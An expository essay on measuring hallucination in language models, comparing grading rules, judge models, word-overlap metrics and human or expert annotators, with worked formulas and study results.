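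This reply is convincing, but it relies on an idea of truth that doesn't come from the contract. If the hospital's contract is bad because it passes false statements about doses, "false" can't just mean "false under this contract", because that contract passes them. The hospital could compare the verdicts with those of a better contract, perhaps one with current guidelines and an experienced pharmacist, but it would prefer that contract because its verdicts are more likely to match what the drug does to patients. So to choose between contracts, a supporter of the contract view still needs something like the second view, that a false claim is a fault whatever the reference contains. Liu and colleagues partly accept this limit when they describe their aim as measuring consistency with a stated reference, not absolute truth.

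Stating the contract doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation. A developer could grade the same answers under ten contracts and publish only the lowest hallucination rate, with an accurate and complete description of the contract that produced it. Readers would know what the developer had measured, but not that the other nine contracts gave higher rates. The developer could avoid this by committing to a contract before running the model, or by publishing all ten rates.

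## Whether a claim missing from the reference is a false claim

Whoever writes an evaluation contract has to decide how the grader should treat a true detail that the reference leaves out. Such details come up constantly when references are short. One test question asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the stored answer is "Melbourne". A small model replied that it flows through "the city of Melbourne, which is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria". That is all true, but a grader who has only the stored answer can't find support for the part about Victoria.

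The reply contains a hallucination under the source-based view, but not under the view that a hallucination is a false claim. Valjakka and colleagues measured how much this one difference can change a hallucination rate.

### The two rules as formulas

They write each rule as a function that equals 1 if an answer is a hallucination and 0 if it isn't. Let a be the answer, C(a) the set of claims in it, and R the reference. $R \models c$ means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim c, and $R \models \neg c$ means that the reference contradicts c. Reference faithfulness is then

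$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R) = 1 \iff R \not\models c \text{ for some } c \in C(a)$$

so one claim without support is enough to fail the answer. For the other rule, let D be the set of specific, checkable claims, such as those that give a date or a name, and F the set of false claims. Factual correctness is then

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R) = 1 \iff \text{some } c \in C(a) \text{ has } R \models \neg c \text{ or } c \in D \cap F$$

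so an answer fails if the reference contradicts one of its claims or if one of its checkable details is false. Here are the paper's four standard cases, applied to the Yarra question:

| Case | Answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer alone | "Melbourne." | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answer, false detail | "Melbourne, the capital of Queensland." | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | "Sydney." | 1 | 1 |
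| Correct answer, true detail | "Melbourne, the capital of Victoria." | 1 | 0 |

If the reference is correct, it can't support a false claim, so every answer that fails the factual rule also fails the faithfulness rule. The faithfulness rule therefore gives a hallucination rate at least as high as the factual rule's. The gap depends partly on how much the reference leaves out. If a reference contained every relevant truth, it would support every true detail in an answer, and the two rules would almost always agree.

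The factual rule isn't a pure test of truth, though. A true answer fails if it contradicts a mistaken reference. "I am not sure" passes, and a vague falsehood can pass because it isn't specific enough to check.

Some graders look only for contradictions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper on SimpleQA, counts an answer as correct if it includes the stored answer and doesn't contradict it. One sample question in the grading template, which *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025) reprints, asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. The stored answer has only the names, but an answer that adds both daughters' dates of birth is also marked correct. A wrong date of birth wouldn't contradict the stored names either, so a grader who checked only for contradictions would pass an answer that included one.

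### One set of answers, many rates

Valjakka and colleagues took 100 questions from TriviaQA, 101 from HotpotQA and 99 from TruthfulQA. Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered all 300 questions. One annotator labelled the 900 answers by the factual rule, checking claims against the reference first, then against Wikipedia or a web search if the reference didn't settle them. A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271, which gives the kappa of 0.808 mentioned earlier. By the first annotator's labels, the hallucination rate was 38.0% for Gemma, 44.7% for Llama and 51.0% for Mistral.

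Seven judge models then labelled the same answers with different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as "any claim that is not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer", and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. The factual prompt required a contradiction or a false specific detail, and warned that a detail isn't a hallucination just because the reference lacks it. The published error counts imply these hallucination rates for Mistral's 300 answers, for which the human figure is 51.0%:

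| Judge model | Faithfulness prompt | Factual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.7% | 46.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.0% | 35.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.3% | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 52.3% |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged all 153 answers that the annotator had labelled as hallucinations, along with 144 of the 147 that the annotator had passed. Its kappa with the annotator was 0.021, barely better than chance. With the factual prompt, its kappa rose to 0.619.

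The choice of rule also changed the gap between the models' rates. Mistral's rate was 6 percentage points above Llama's according to the human labels, but 18 points above according to GPT-5.4's faithfulness verdicts. Mistral's answers tended to be longer, so they probably included more details that the reference didn't cover.

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 778 of the 900 answers. The annotator found hallucinations in 51% of the flagged answers, only slightly more than the 45% among all answers. So with references this short, a flag for unsupported content was weak evidence that an answer contained anything false. A pass was much more informative, since the annotator found hallucinations in only 4 of the 122 answers that passed.

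The factual prompt didn't help every judge. With it, Llama-3-8B missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral's answers. All seven judges had passed a check on six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition, so Llama could apply the rule in easy cases. Valjakka and colleagues attribute its failure to the difficulty small models have with realistic answers.

### Two judges, one instruction

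GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were the most advanced judges in the study. Given the same faithfulness prompt and the same answers from Mistral, GPT-5.4 labelled 99.0% of the answers as hallucinations and Claude labelled 54.3%. Switching Claude to the factual prompt raised its kappa with the annotator only from 0.693 to 0.706, so Claude seems to have been accepting true claims that were missing from the reference even under the faithfulness prompt.

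Valjakka and colleagues call the criterion in the faithfulness prompt ambiguous and conclude that a judge model's default reading of it is a choice about how to evaluate. They didn't establish why the two judges read it differently, but the wording leaves some room for interpretation. A judge could take "not supported" to cover everything beyond the reference or only claims that matter to the question.

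But the prompt also ruled out outside knowledge, which a judge needs to confirm that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. So GPT-5.4 probably followed the instruction more literally, and Claude agreed with the annotator because it didn't. An evaluator who wanted strict faithfulness would have reason to distrust Claude's verdicts here. One who wanted factual correctness but wrote the wrong prompt might not notice the mistake with Claude as the judge, and would get a very different rate after switching to GPT-5.4.

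### Whether the added detail is the cause

The two prompts differed in more than their definition of hallucination. The factual one was longer and led the judge through a series of yes-or-no questions, so clearer instructions might have produced the improvement. To find out, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a faithfulness prompt with a similar series of questions and a short factual prompt without one. The short factual prompt included the sentence "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true." GPT-5-mini graded all 900 answers with each of the four prompts:

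| | Short prompt | Prompt with a series of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 72.7% flagged, kappa 0.409 | 78.1% flagged, kappa 0.305 |
| Factual correctness | 43.8% flagged, kappa 0.714 | 44.1% flagged, kappa 0.739 |

Changing the rule lowered the hallucination rate by about 29 points with the short prompts and 34 with the longer ones. Adding the questions barely changed the results of the factual prompt and moved those of the faithfulness prompt further from the human labels. The team separately tested an even longer factual prompt and found no consistent improvement.

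Another experiment tested whether the additions caused the false positives. The team took 140 answers that both annotators had passed and used GPT-5.6 Sol to cut each one to its core answer only by deleting words. People then checked the shortened answers without seeing the judge's labels and rejected two in which the deletion had gone wrong. In the other 138, the average length fell from 48 words to 16.

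GPT-5-mini graded both versions with the faithfulness prompt. It flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). It flagged 45 answers, including the one about the Yarra, only in full, and four only when shortened.

This is good evidence that extra material causes more than half of these false positives. It doesn't show how many come from true facts, because the deletions also removed other things. For example, one model began its answer by describing itself as "a helpful and honest AI", which no reference answer is likely to support. Something else must be causing the remaining false positives, since 32 of the shortened answers still failed.

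### Entailment and word overlap

An entailment model, another kind of automatic grader, is trained to estimate whether one text follows from another, so it applies the faithfulness rule almost literally. Valjakka and colleagues used one with 11 billion parameters and flagged an answer if the estimated probability that it followed from the reference was below 50%. The model flagged 863 of the 900 answers. By the human labels, 468 of those flags were false positives, and it missed only six hallucinations. Many false positives are to be expected with such short references, since a single word rarely gives enough evidence for a whole paragraph.

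ROUGE-L, a much simpler method from 2004, compares wording. Suppose the answer has m words, the reference has n, and the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order has length ℓ, ignoring any words in between. The usual score is

$$F = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

A word-overlap score is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no words in common. Researchers label an answer a hallucination if its score falls below a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5.

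*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of how scoring answers by word overlap can go wrong. The score is twice the number of matching words divided by the total number of words in the model's answer and the stored answer, and the threshold for passing is 0.3. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model answered, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The stored answer is "1813", so only one word matches, and the correct answer fails with a score of 2/13, or 0.15. Asked how many episodes are in a season of *Grey's Anatomy*, a model answered "23 episodes" when the stored answer was "24 episodes". The word "episodes" matches, so the wrong answer passes with a score of 2/4, or 0.5.

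At a threshold of 0.3, ROUGE-L penalizes extra words much as a strict faithfulness grader penalizes extra claims. Janiak and colleagues ran Mistral-7B on 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google. Only 7.8% of its answers were correct by ROUGE-L, compared with 39.0% according to a judge model, GPT-4o-mini. When the prompt included five examples of very short answers, the ROUGE-L figure rose to 20.9% and the judge's fell to 35.8%. The large improvement on ROUGE-L seems mainly to reflect Mistral writing shorter answers.

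In Valjakka and colleagues' study, ROUGE-L erred in the opposite direction. For each model, they used the threshold that best matched the human labels rather than a standard one. These thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, low enough to pass long correct answers. At Mistral's threshold of 0.03, an answer of up to 65 words passes if it contains the word in a one-word reference. Many wrong answers also share a word with the reference, so ROUGE-L missed 81 of Mistral's 153 hallucinations while wrongly flagging only 12 sound answers.

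| Grader | Mistral's hallucination rate | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 51.0% | – | – |
| Entailment model | 96.3% | 138 | 2 |
| ROUGE-L, tuned threshold | 28.0% | 12 | 81 |
| BERTScore, tuned threshold | 47.3% | 40 | 51 |

BERTScore compares the meanings of words as a language model represents them. Its rate looks accurate only because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. ROUGE-L also ranked the models differently from the annotator, giving Mistral the lowest hallucination rate of the three when the annotator had given it the highest.

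Researchers also use these labels to test hallucination detectors, which are programs that try to spot hallucinations without seeing the right answer. Janiak and colleagues tested one that measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. On Mistral's answers to the Google questions, it had an 85% chance of ranking a hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a sound one when ROUGE-L supplied the labels, and a 58% chance when the judge model did. Random guessing would score 50%. Ranking the answers by length alone scored 93% with ROUGE-L's labels and 63% with the judge model's. A detector could therefore score very well on ROUGE-L's labels while doing little more than flagging long answers.

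Such problems aren't confined to ROUGE-L. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues tested six sets of hallucination metrics on the output of 37 models and found that the metrics' results often differed from human judgments.

### Labelling true additions separately

Researchers on summarization faced the same problem before chatbots were common. Maynez and colleagues discuss a summary that correctly dates a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article doesn't give the year. They note that the field had no agreed view on such additions. In their data, most unsupported additions were false, but Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of the unsupported content they examined was true. The chance that a claim missing from the source is false evidently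 depends on the subject and on which system wrote the claim.

An evaluator can avoid choosing between the rules by recording more than one label. *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of labelled answers that models wrote from supplied texts, counts details missing from the text as hallucinations even if they may be true. It also tags those that may be true as "implicit_true", so anyone using the data can exclude them.

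Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, went further and gave acceptable additions a category of their own. They collected 660 summaries by ten models and asked annotators to label unsupported passages as unwanted, questionable or benign. A benign passage is one that the source doesn't support but that a reader would accept because of general knowledge, common sense or logic. This affected some models much more than others:

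| Model | Summaries with unwanted passages | Summaries with any of the three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% (1st) | 65.6% (joint 2nd) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% (2nd) | 62.3% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% (4th) | 83.6% (joint 7th) |

These models are old, and the rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose source texts whose summaries automatic detectors had often disagreed about. Agreement among the annotators was also low on which passages were benign or questionable. An extra category makes borderline cases visible, but people still have to decide which passages belong in it.

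A related problem is how to classify a claim that nobody can check. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) has a judge model search the web for each claim and count it as true if the search can't settle it, so only clear falsehoods count as hallucinations. HalluLens counts claims that Wikipedia can't settle as hallucinations. An invented detail about an obscure village might therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

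### What human faithfulness labels would settle

The study by Valjakka and colleagues covers only questions in English, with short stored answers and replies from three small models. The replies were also short by current standards, because the researchers capped them at about 100 tokens, which cut off 258 of the 900 mid-text. Longer replies were harder to grade. Even with the factual prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 18–19% of complete replies of 96 tokens or more, compared with 4–5% of replies of up to 32 tokens.

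The human labels may contain mistakes too. One answer that both annotators passed describes an ancient method of painting statues called "flesh-toning". The researchers didn't record how often the annotators consulted outside sources, so it isn't clear whether anyone looked up the method.

A more basic limit is that the study defines errors by the factual rule. Even a perfect faithfulness grader would appear to make many false positives and no false negatives, as long as the references were correct. The one-sided errors of GPT-5.4 and the entailment model therefore partly result from the comparison. Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge that these are errors only relative to factual correctness, and that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries and for answers from retrieved documents.

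They leave a comparison with human faithfulness labels to later work. Having people label the same 900 answers by the faithfulness rule would show whether GPT-5.4 was an accurate strict grader. If people also failed nearly all of the 144 Mistral answers that GPT-5.4 flagged and the annotator had passed, then GPT-5.4 applied the rule correctly and Claude was too lenient. If people passed many of those answers, perhaps because they didn't think common knowledge needed support, then GPT-5.4 was too strict by either rule. The labels would also show whether the 32 shortened answers that still failed really lacked support or whether GPT-5-mini had misjudged them.

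The annotators would have to work carefully, because people easily miss unsupported claims. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original RAGTruth labels with a refined set, which marks hallucinated passages in 676 answers where the original annotators marked none. Of all the passages the refined labels added, 39% were generalizations that went beyond the source and 25% were faulty numbers or logic. Only 8% came from the model's prior knowledge.

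Another useful test would be to repeat the experiment with a longer reference, such as an encyclopedia paragraph, in place of each stored answer. According to the formulas, the gap between the two rates would shrink as the reference covered more of the true details. If GPT-5.4 still failed nearly every answer, short references couldn't be the main reason for its 99%.

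## Who should grade

Valjakka and colleagues had to treat one annotator's verdicts as correct to count a judge model's mistakes. Every evaluator has to trust some grader, and different graders have access to different facts. An annotator can read the reference, a doctor can draw on years of practice, and the person an answer describes remembers things nobody wrote down. An expert can cost several hundred dollars an hour, while a judge model costs a fraction of a cent per verdict.

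### Trained annotators

Trained annotators do best when checking an answer against a text, because the text contains everything they need. They can also learn an unusual rule, such as HalluScore's exemption for hesitant answers, and look up facts that the reference doesn't cover. But they are slow, as HalluHard's human checkers found, and they miss hallucinations, as the original RAGTruth annotators did.

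Readers often can't tell how well annotators judged hallucinations. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 61 papers published between 2019 and 2024 in leading venues for language research. Nearly half of the evaluations were about summarization.

Definitions varied widely. Most evaluations compared the output with its source, and only seven with outside knowledge. For 11, the surveyors couldn't tell what the annotators had checked the output against. Twenty-four treated hallucination as a single phenomenon, while 20 divided it into several types or degrees. One definition, written with patient safety in mind, covered missing information as well as errors. Under another, annotators had to give a score of 1 "even if there is one stuff that is not correct", and to give gibberish a 1 as well.

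Many papers also left out details that a reader would need to judge the labels:

| Detail | Evaluations without it, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Quality checks, such as a pilot study or training | 41 |
| Annotators' pay | 37 |
| The screen or form the annotators used | 34 |
| Any figure for agreement between annotators | 27 |
| Annotators' skills or qualifications | 19 |
| Guidelines | 18 |
| Who the annotators were | 12 or 14 (the survey gives both figures) |
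| Number of annotators | 11 |
| A definition of hallucination | 5 |

Only eight evaluations gave all ten details that Schmidtová and colleagues considered most important, and six included examples to guide the annotators. Of the 37 that reported agreement, 20 had high agreement, 15 medium and two low. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that researchers with poor agreement tend not to report it. Their own survey didn't measure agreement either, since each paper had only one reader, though two of the surveyors later rechecked all the entries.

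### Subject experts

An annotator without medical training may not notice a wrong dose if the rest of the answer looks sensible. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) therefore defines a hallucination as a statement without qualifying language that a competent human expert judges to be incoherent, incorrect or unverified.

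Their case study shows what can go wrong when experts don't do the grading. They collected 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnoses, and got answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a political consultant and a doctor. An automatic scoring program rated the answers on 12 measures. The model's answers got a worse overall hallucination score than the consultant's in politics, but in medicine the doctor's answers scored considerably worse than the model's.

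The program had penalized the way doctors talk. The doctor's answers scored 14.9 for density of factual claims and zero for references to evidence, while the model's scored 5.0 and 1.8. When the researchers pressed the doctor to name a source, the doctor said "med school". Most of the 12 measures count features of wording, so they can't distinguish a confident correct diagnosis from a confident wrong one.

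The study is small and the model is old. Norman and colleagues also assumed the doctor was right and didn't ask a second doctor to check. The study still clearly shows a grader rewarding the appearance of evidence. The researchers partly blame their own procedure, because they wrote the medical questions themselves and didn't decide beforehand whether the doctor should cite sources. They conclude that experts should help design a test from the start.

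The obvious objection to expert grading is its cost, which proponents put at several hundred dollars an hour. They reply that this is tiny compared with the cost of training a model, and that many teams can reuse an expert's work on later models. That's a good reply for questions with stored answers, though medical answers need updating when the advice changes. It's less convincing for long answers, because each new model writes different ones and somebody has to grade them again.

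### The person the answer is about

Adam Kalai knows without consulting a database that 3 July is not his birthday. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus used this kind of knowledge to test models. He asked them for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the errors himself. He caught small mistakes, such as a doctorate dated 2007 instead of 2008, and claims that no public record could settle, such as an interest in photography.

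The paper gives the number of models as 29, but its full ranking lists 33. Thirteen of those made no errors, Grok 4 made nine, and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, made at least ten. These are counts, not rates. The longest answer, from gpt-oss-20b, was eight times the length of the shortest, from gpt-5-nano, which made no errors. gpt-5-nano may have made fewer errors partly because it made fewer claims.

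Grading a biography of oneself takes little effort, but the method is hard to extend because each new biography must be graded by its subject. Other people can't check the subject's judgments about private matters, and the subject may misremember a date or have a reason to reject an unflattering claim.

Monperrus also tested whether judge models could do the grading, and measured them by F1. This score combines precision, the share of a grader's flags that are right, with recall, the share of real hallucinations that the grader flags:

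$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In the first section's invented example, 20 of the 100 claims were hallucinations. The judge flagged 24 claims, 14 of them correctly. Its precision is 14/24, or 0.58, its recall is 14/20, or 0.70, and its F1 is 0.64. A judge that flagged all 100 claims would have perfect recall but a precision of only 0.20, for an F1 of 0.33. F1 doesn't depend on how many sound claims the judge correctly passes.

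Gemini 3 Pro had the highest F1, at 0.93, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.81 and GPT-5.2 at 0.74. GPT-4o-mini got only 0.29. But the judges had a list of the false claims Monperrus had already found in the biographies and only had to recognize them in the text. Gemini 3 Pro was the best judge even though it made four errors in its own biography of Monperrus. Monperrus acknowledges that a judge using a list like this can't detect a new error.

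### Judge models

Judge models can grade thousands of answers quickly, and researchers are using them more often. Schmidtová and colleagues found one hallucination paper from 2023 that used them and 40 from 2024. A judge model that has the source document mainly has to check the answer carefully against it, but one without any reference or search tool has to rely on what it learned in training.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares six judges on 9,852 items from six existing datasets. Five are decision models (jev, d1, clef, pplx and gpt-6-luna), which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and give a probability for each instead of writing text. The sixth, gpt-6-sol, is an ordinary language model.

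The table shows each judge's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated items it flags and the share of sound items it passes. A judge that flagged everything would score 50%.

| Type of hallucination | Best decision model | Worst decision model | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction: conflicts with a known fact | pplx, 78.9% | d1, 67.8% | 81.6% |
| Factual fabrication: invented or unverifiable claims | gpt-6-luna, 82.7% | d1, 70.5% | 82.1% |
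| Context inconsistency: not supported by the supplied text | pplx, 82.7% | gpt-6-luna, 64.0% | 82.7% |
| Logical inconsistency: the response contradicts itself | pplx, 73.3% | d1, 58.5% | 77.1% |
| Instruction inconsistency: breaks an explicit instruction | pplx, 71.1% | gpt-6-luna, 54.2% | 78.9% |

The best decision models roughly matched gpt-6-sol on fabrication and on checking against a text, but no decision model was best at everything. gpt-6-luna was the best judge of fabrication and the worst decision model on context. The types were tested on different datasets, which may explain some of these differences. The last type also stretches the word "hallucination", because a reply that exceeds a word limit breaks an instruction but needn't contain a false claim, an unsupported claim or a guess.

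Decision models are cheap. Grading all the items cost about $31 with gpt-6-sol and 21 cents with pplx. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on 4,850 other judgments, where jev scored 1.7 percentage points lower than GPT-6 at 1/277 of the price.

Two graders with the same balanced accuracy can make opposite mistakes. On context inconsistency, pplx and gpt-6-sol were two such graders. pplx missed 31.5% of the hallucinated items and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound ones, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. About 35% of the items contained this kind of hallucination, so grading with pplx would give a hallucination rate of about 26%, and grading with gpt-6-sol about 52%.

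A judge's stated confidence only roughly predicts its mistakes. gpt-6-sol gave at least 90% confidence for 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. Still, Liu, Xue and colleagues raised balanced accuracy by sending the best decision model's least confident verdicts to a second decision model, and sometimes to a third. Accuracy reached 82.2% on factual contradiction and 84.6% each on fabrication and context, at 1–3% of gpt-6-sol's cost. The method hardly helped with logical and instruction errors.

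### How the grader changes the ranking

Researchers need a grader's labels to compare hallucination detectors, so changing the grader can change which detector looks best. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues tested six detectors on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the Google questions, first with labels from the word-overlap score ROUGE-L and then with labels from GPT-4o-mini. The percentages are each detector's chance of ranking a hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a sound one:

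| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 82.5% (1st) | 63.2% (4th) |
| Eigenscore | 81.6% (2nd) | 68.6% (3rd) |
| Semantic entropy | 77.8% (3rd) | 74.2% (1st) |
| Perplexity | 70.9% (4th) | 70.0% (2nd) |
| Length-normalized entropy | 52.1% (5th) | 60.5% (5th) |
| LogDet | 51.1% (6th) | 51.5% (6th) |

A developer who trusted ROUGE-L would choose eRank, which looks for signs of hallucination in the tested model's internal representations. One who trusted the judge model would choose semantic entropy, which measures how much the tested model's repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning.

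To compare the labels, three people graded 200 of Mistral's answers, including many on which ROUGE-L and the judge model disagreed. On this deliberately difficult sample, ROUGE-L and the judge model each caught about 96% of the hallucinations, but 74% of the judge model's flags were right, compared with only 40% of ROUGE-L's. The judge model's ranking is therefore more believable, though about a quarter of its flags were wrong.

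Kulkarni and colleagues compared automatic graders with human labels on five datasets and found that the best grader also depends on the data. GPT-4 did best on two datasets, a combination of several graders did best on another two, and a method that generates questions about the answer did best on the fifth. Critic, a program trained on dialogue, scored 0.83 on one dialogue dataset but 0.53 on a question-answering dataset, about the same as guessing. GPT-4 had the best average, 0.74, though the graders' scores aren't strictly comparable because they come from two different measures.

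The choice of grader also affected conclusions about the models. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer. A program that compares an answer's meaning with the source gave them low scores for declining, while GPT-4 and Critic gave them high scores.

### When graders agree on the wrong thing

Evaluators often defend a grader by showing that it agrees with another grader. High agreement is good evidence that both apply the same rule consistently, but it might not be the rule the evaluator intended. The scoring program that penalized the doctor would presumably have agreed closely with a second program built on the same 12 measures.

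Kulkarni and colleagues found a real case of this on two dialogue datasets, where the correct verdicts of two of their programs overlapped by more than 80%. Both programs labelled every response a hallucination. Most of the responses were hallucinated, so the programs also appeared fairly accurate.

For *MISHAP-Bench*, Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) had people regrade answers from two earlier hallucination tests for audio models. The original scoring rules, which compare answers with stored ones, gave much higher hallucination rates than the human graders did, because the rules could count an answer as hallucinated when it admitted uncertainty or corrected a false assumption in the question. A fixed scoring rule is consistent, but here it measured whether the answer was correct, while the human graders looked for unsupported claims.

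Valjakka and colleagues, whose judge prompts showed how much the stated rule matters, also point out that two annotators who agree on reference faithfulness haven't shown that their labels measure factual correctness. A more useful way to check which rule graders are applying is to include answers that would get different labels under different rules. If a grader fails the reply about Melbourne and Victoria, for example, it is probably applying the strict source-based rule. These answers need to be realistic, because a judge such as Llama-3-8B can apply a rule correctly to simple cases and still fail on real ones.

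Even good graders may disagree, because some claims are ambiguous, as Schmidtová and colleagues point out. They ask reviewers not to reject a paper for low agreement if its researchers took proper care.

### Judges that share the model's mistakes

Judge models may make the same factual errors as the models they grade. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-32B all gave the wrong year, 2007, for Monperrus's doctorate. If one of them graded a biography of Monperrus written by another without checking a source, it would probably accept that date.

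Using one model to grade others without an answer key can distort comparisons between them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a company's most accurate model was the judge, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. It also underrated stronger models because it couldn't recognize right answers to questions it got wrong.

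Using several judges helps less than one might expect. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide roughly as much information as this number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

A panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. This is n if the errors are uncorrelated and 1 if the judges always make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to what a grader does when checking an answer against its source. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had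 been independent, the expected figure would have been 99.99%.

In Kohli's study, a verdict is right if it matches the majority of 100 human annotators. The annotators often disagreed about the harder sentences, so some of the judges' errors may be defensible readings. About half of the mistakes that all nine judges shared were verdicts of "contradiction", though the human majority chose that answer for only 16.5% of the items. A panel with this bias would tend to report too many intrinsic hallucinations.

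Judge models from different companies still tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Using a different type of judge may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of jev's confident errors.

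The best reply is that a small set of human labels can reveal the shared mistakes. Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the errors that judges have in common. An evaluator can then correct the hallucination rate as well. If a judge has a false-positive rate f and a false-negative rate g, and reports a hallucination rate m, the true rate r is

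$$r = \frac{m - f}{1 - f - g}$$

In the first section's example, m is 24%, f is 12.5% and g is 30%, so r is 0.115/0.575, or 20%, which is correct. The same formula turns the 26% from pplx and the 52% from gpt-6-sol into 35%.

Those corrections are exact only because the error rates come from the same items as the hallucination rates. Estimates from a small sample are rougher. If people check 100 sound answers and the judge has flagged 29 of them, its false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 38%. The error rates can also change with the model being graded, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends checking each pair of judge and model separately. And the sample won't reveal mistakes the human graders share, such as believing a popular myth they don't think to look up.

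An evaluator who uses the sample to improve a judge also needs fresh answers to test it on. Soi and colleagues had seven graduate researchers label 1,000 responses, then revised their judge's instructions wherever it disagreed with the labels, so good agreement on those responses would be weak evidence that the judge is accurate. The judge also closely matched the hallucination rates human graders found in answers from the two earlier tests, which is stronger evidence.

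### Choosing a grader for a given use

To choose a grader for a particular use, an evaluator could start with a few hundred answers from that use. Two people with access to the relevant facts would grade them separately by the intended rule, then resolve their disagreements. Any two careful readers might do for summaries of leases, but both people should be pharmacists for drug doses, and one should be the subject for a biography. Each candidate grader would then grade the same answers, and the evaluator would compare the candidates' false positives and false negatives.

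The best judge also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a company checks 1,000 answers against their sources, 35% of them contain a hallucination, and the judges make errors at the rates that Liu, Xue and colleagues measured:

| Judge | Hallucinations missed | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| pplx | 110 | 21 |
| gpt-6-sol | 21 | 187 |

As the grader, gpt-6-sol catches 89 more hallucinations but raises 166 more false alarms. Price aside, it is the better choice if a missed hallucination does more than about 1.9 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only 5% of the answers contained a hallucination, that threshold would rise to about 19 times.

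## Which statements are graded and how a rate is computed

Two graders who make no mistakes can report different hallucination rates for the same answers, because one may grade sentences that the other skips or divide by a different total. On the contract view, the sentences open to grading are the language of the contract, which evaluators often leave vague.

Some sentences are easy to leave out of grading, such as "Would you like a shorter version?", which can't be true or false. Others are harder to decide on, because they look like statements of fact but aren't meant to be read that way, or because graders can't agree on what they mean. An answer can also mislead someone without containing a false sentence.

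### Fiction, opinions and vague words

If someone asks for a story about a dragon under Oxford Street, no sensible grader would mark the dragon as a hallucination. But stories can also include real places and events. Suppose a user asks for a story set on the *Titanic*, and the model has the ship sink in May 1912, a month late. A grader who exempts everything in a story would pass this, while one who exempts only the invented people and events would fail it. A novelist might not care about the date, but a teacher who wanted the story for a history lesson would. Which grader is right depends on what the user wanted the story for, so it can't be decided from the text alone.

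Graders may also disagree about opinions and vague words. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) gives the example of a tourism text that describes an attraction as close when it is 10 km away, which is close by car but not on foot. Graders might not even agree on whether to grade the word. Mastra's scorer would flag "close" if the supplied text didn't support it. Valjakka and colleagues' factual rule would probably not flag it, because "close" isn't a specific, checkable detail.

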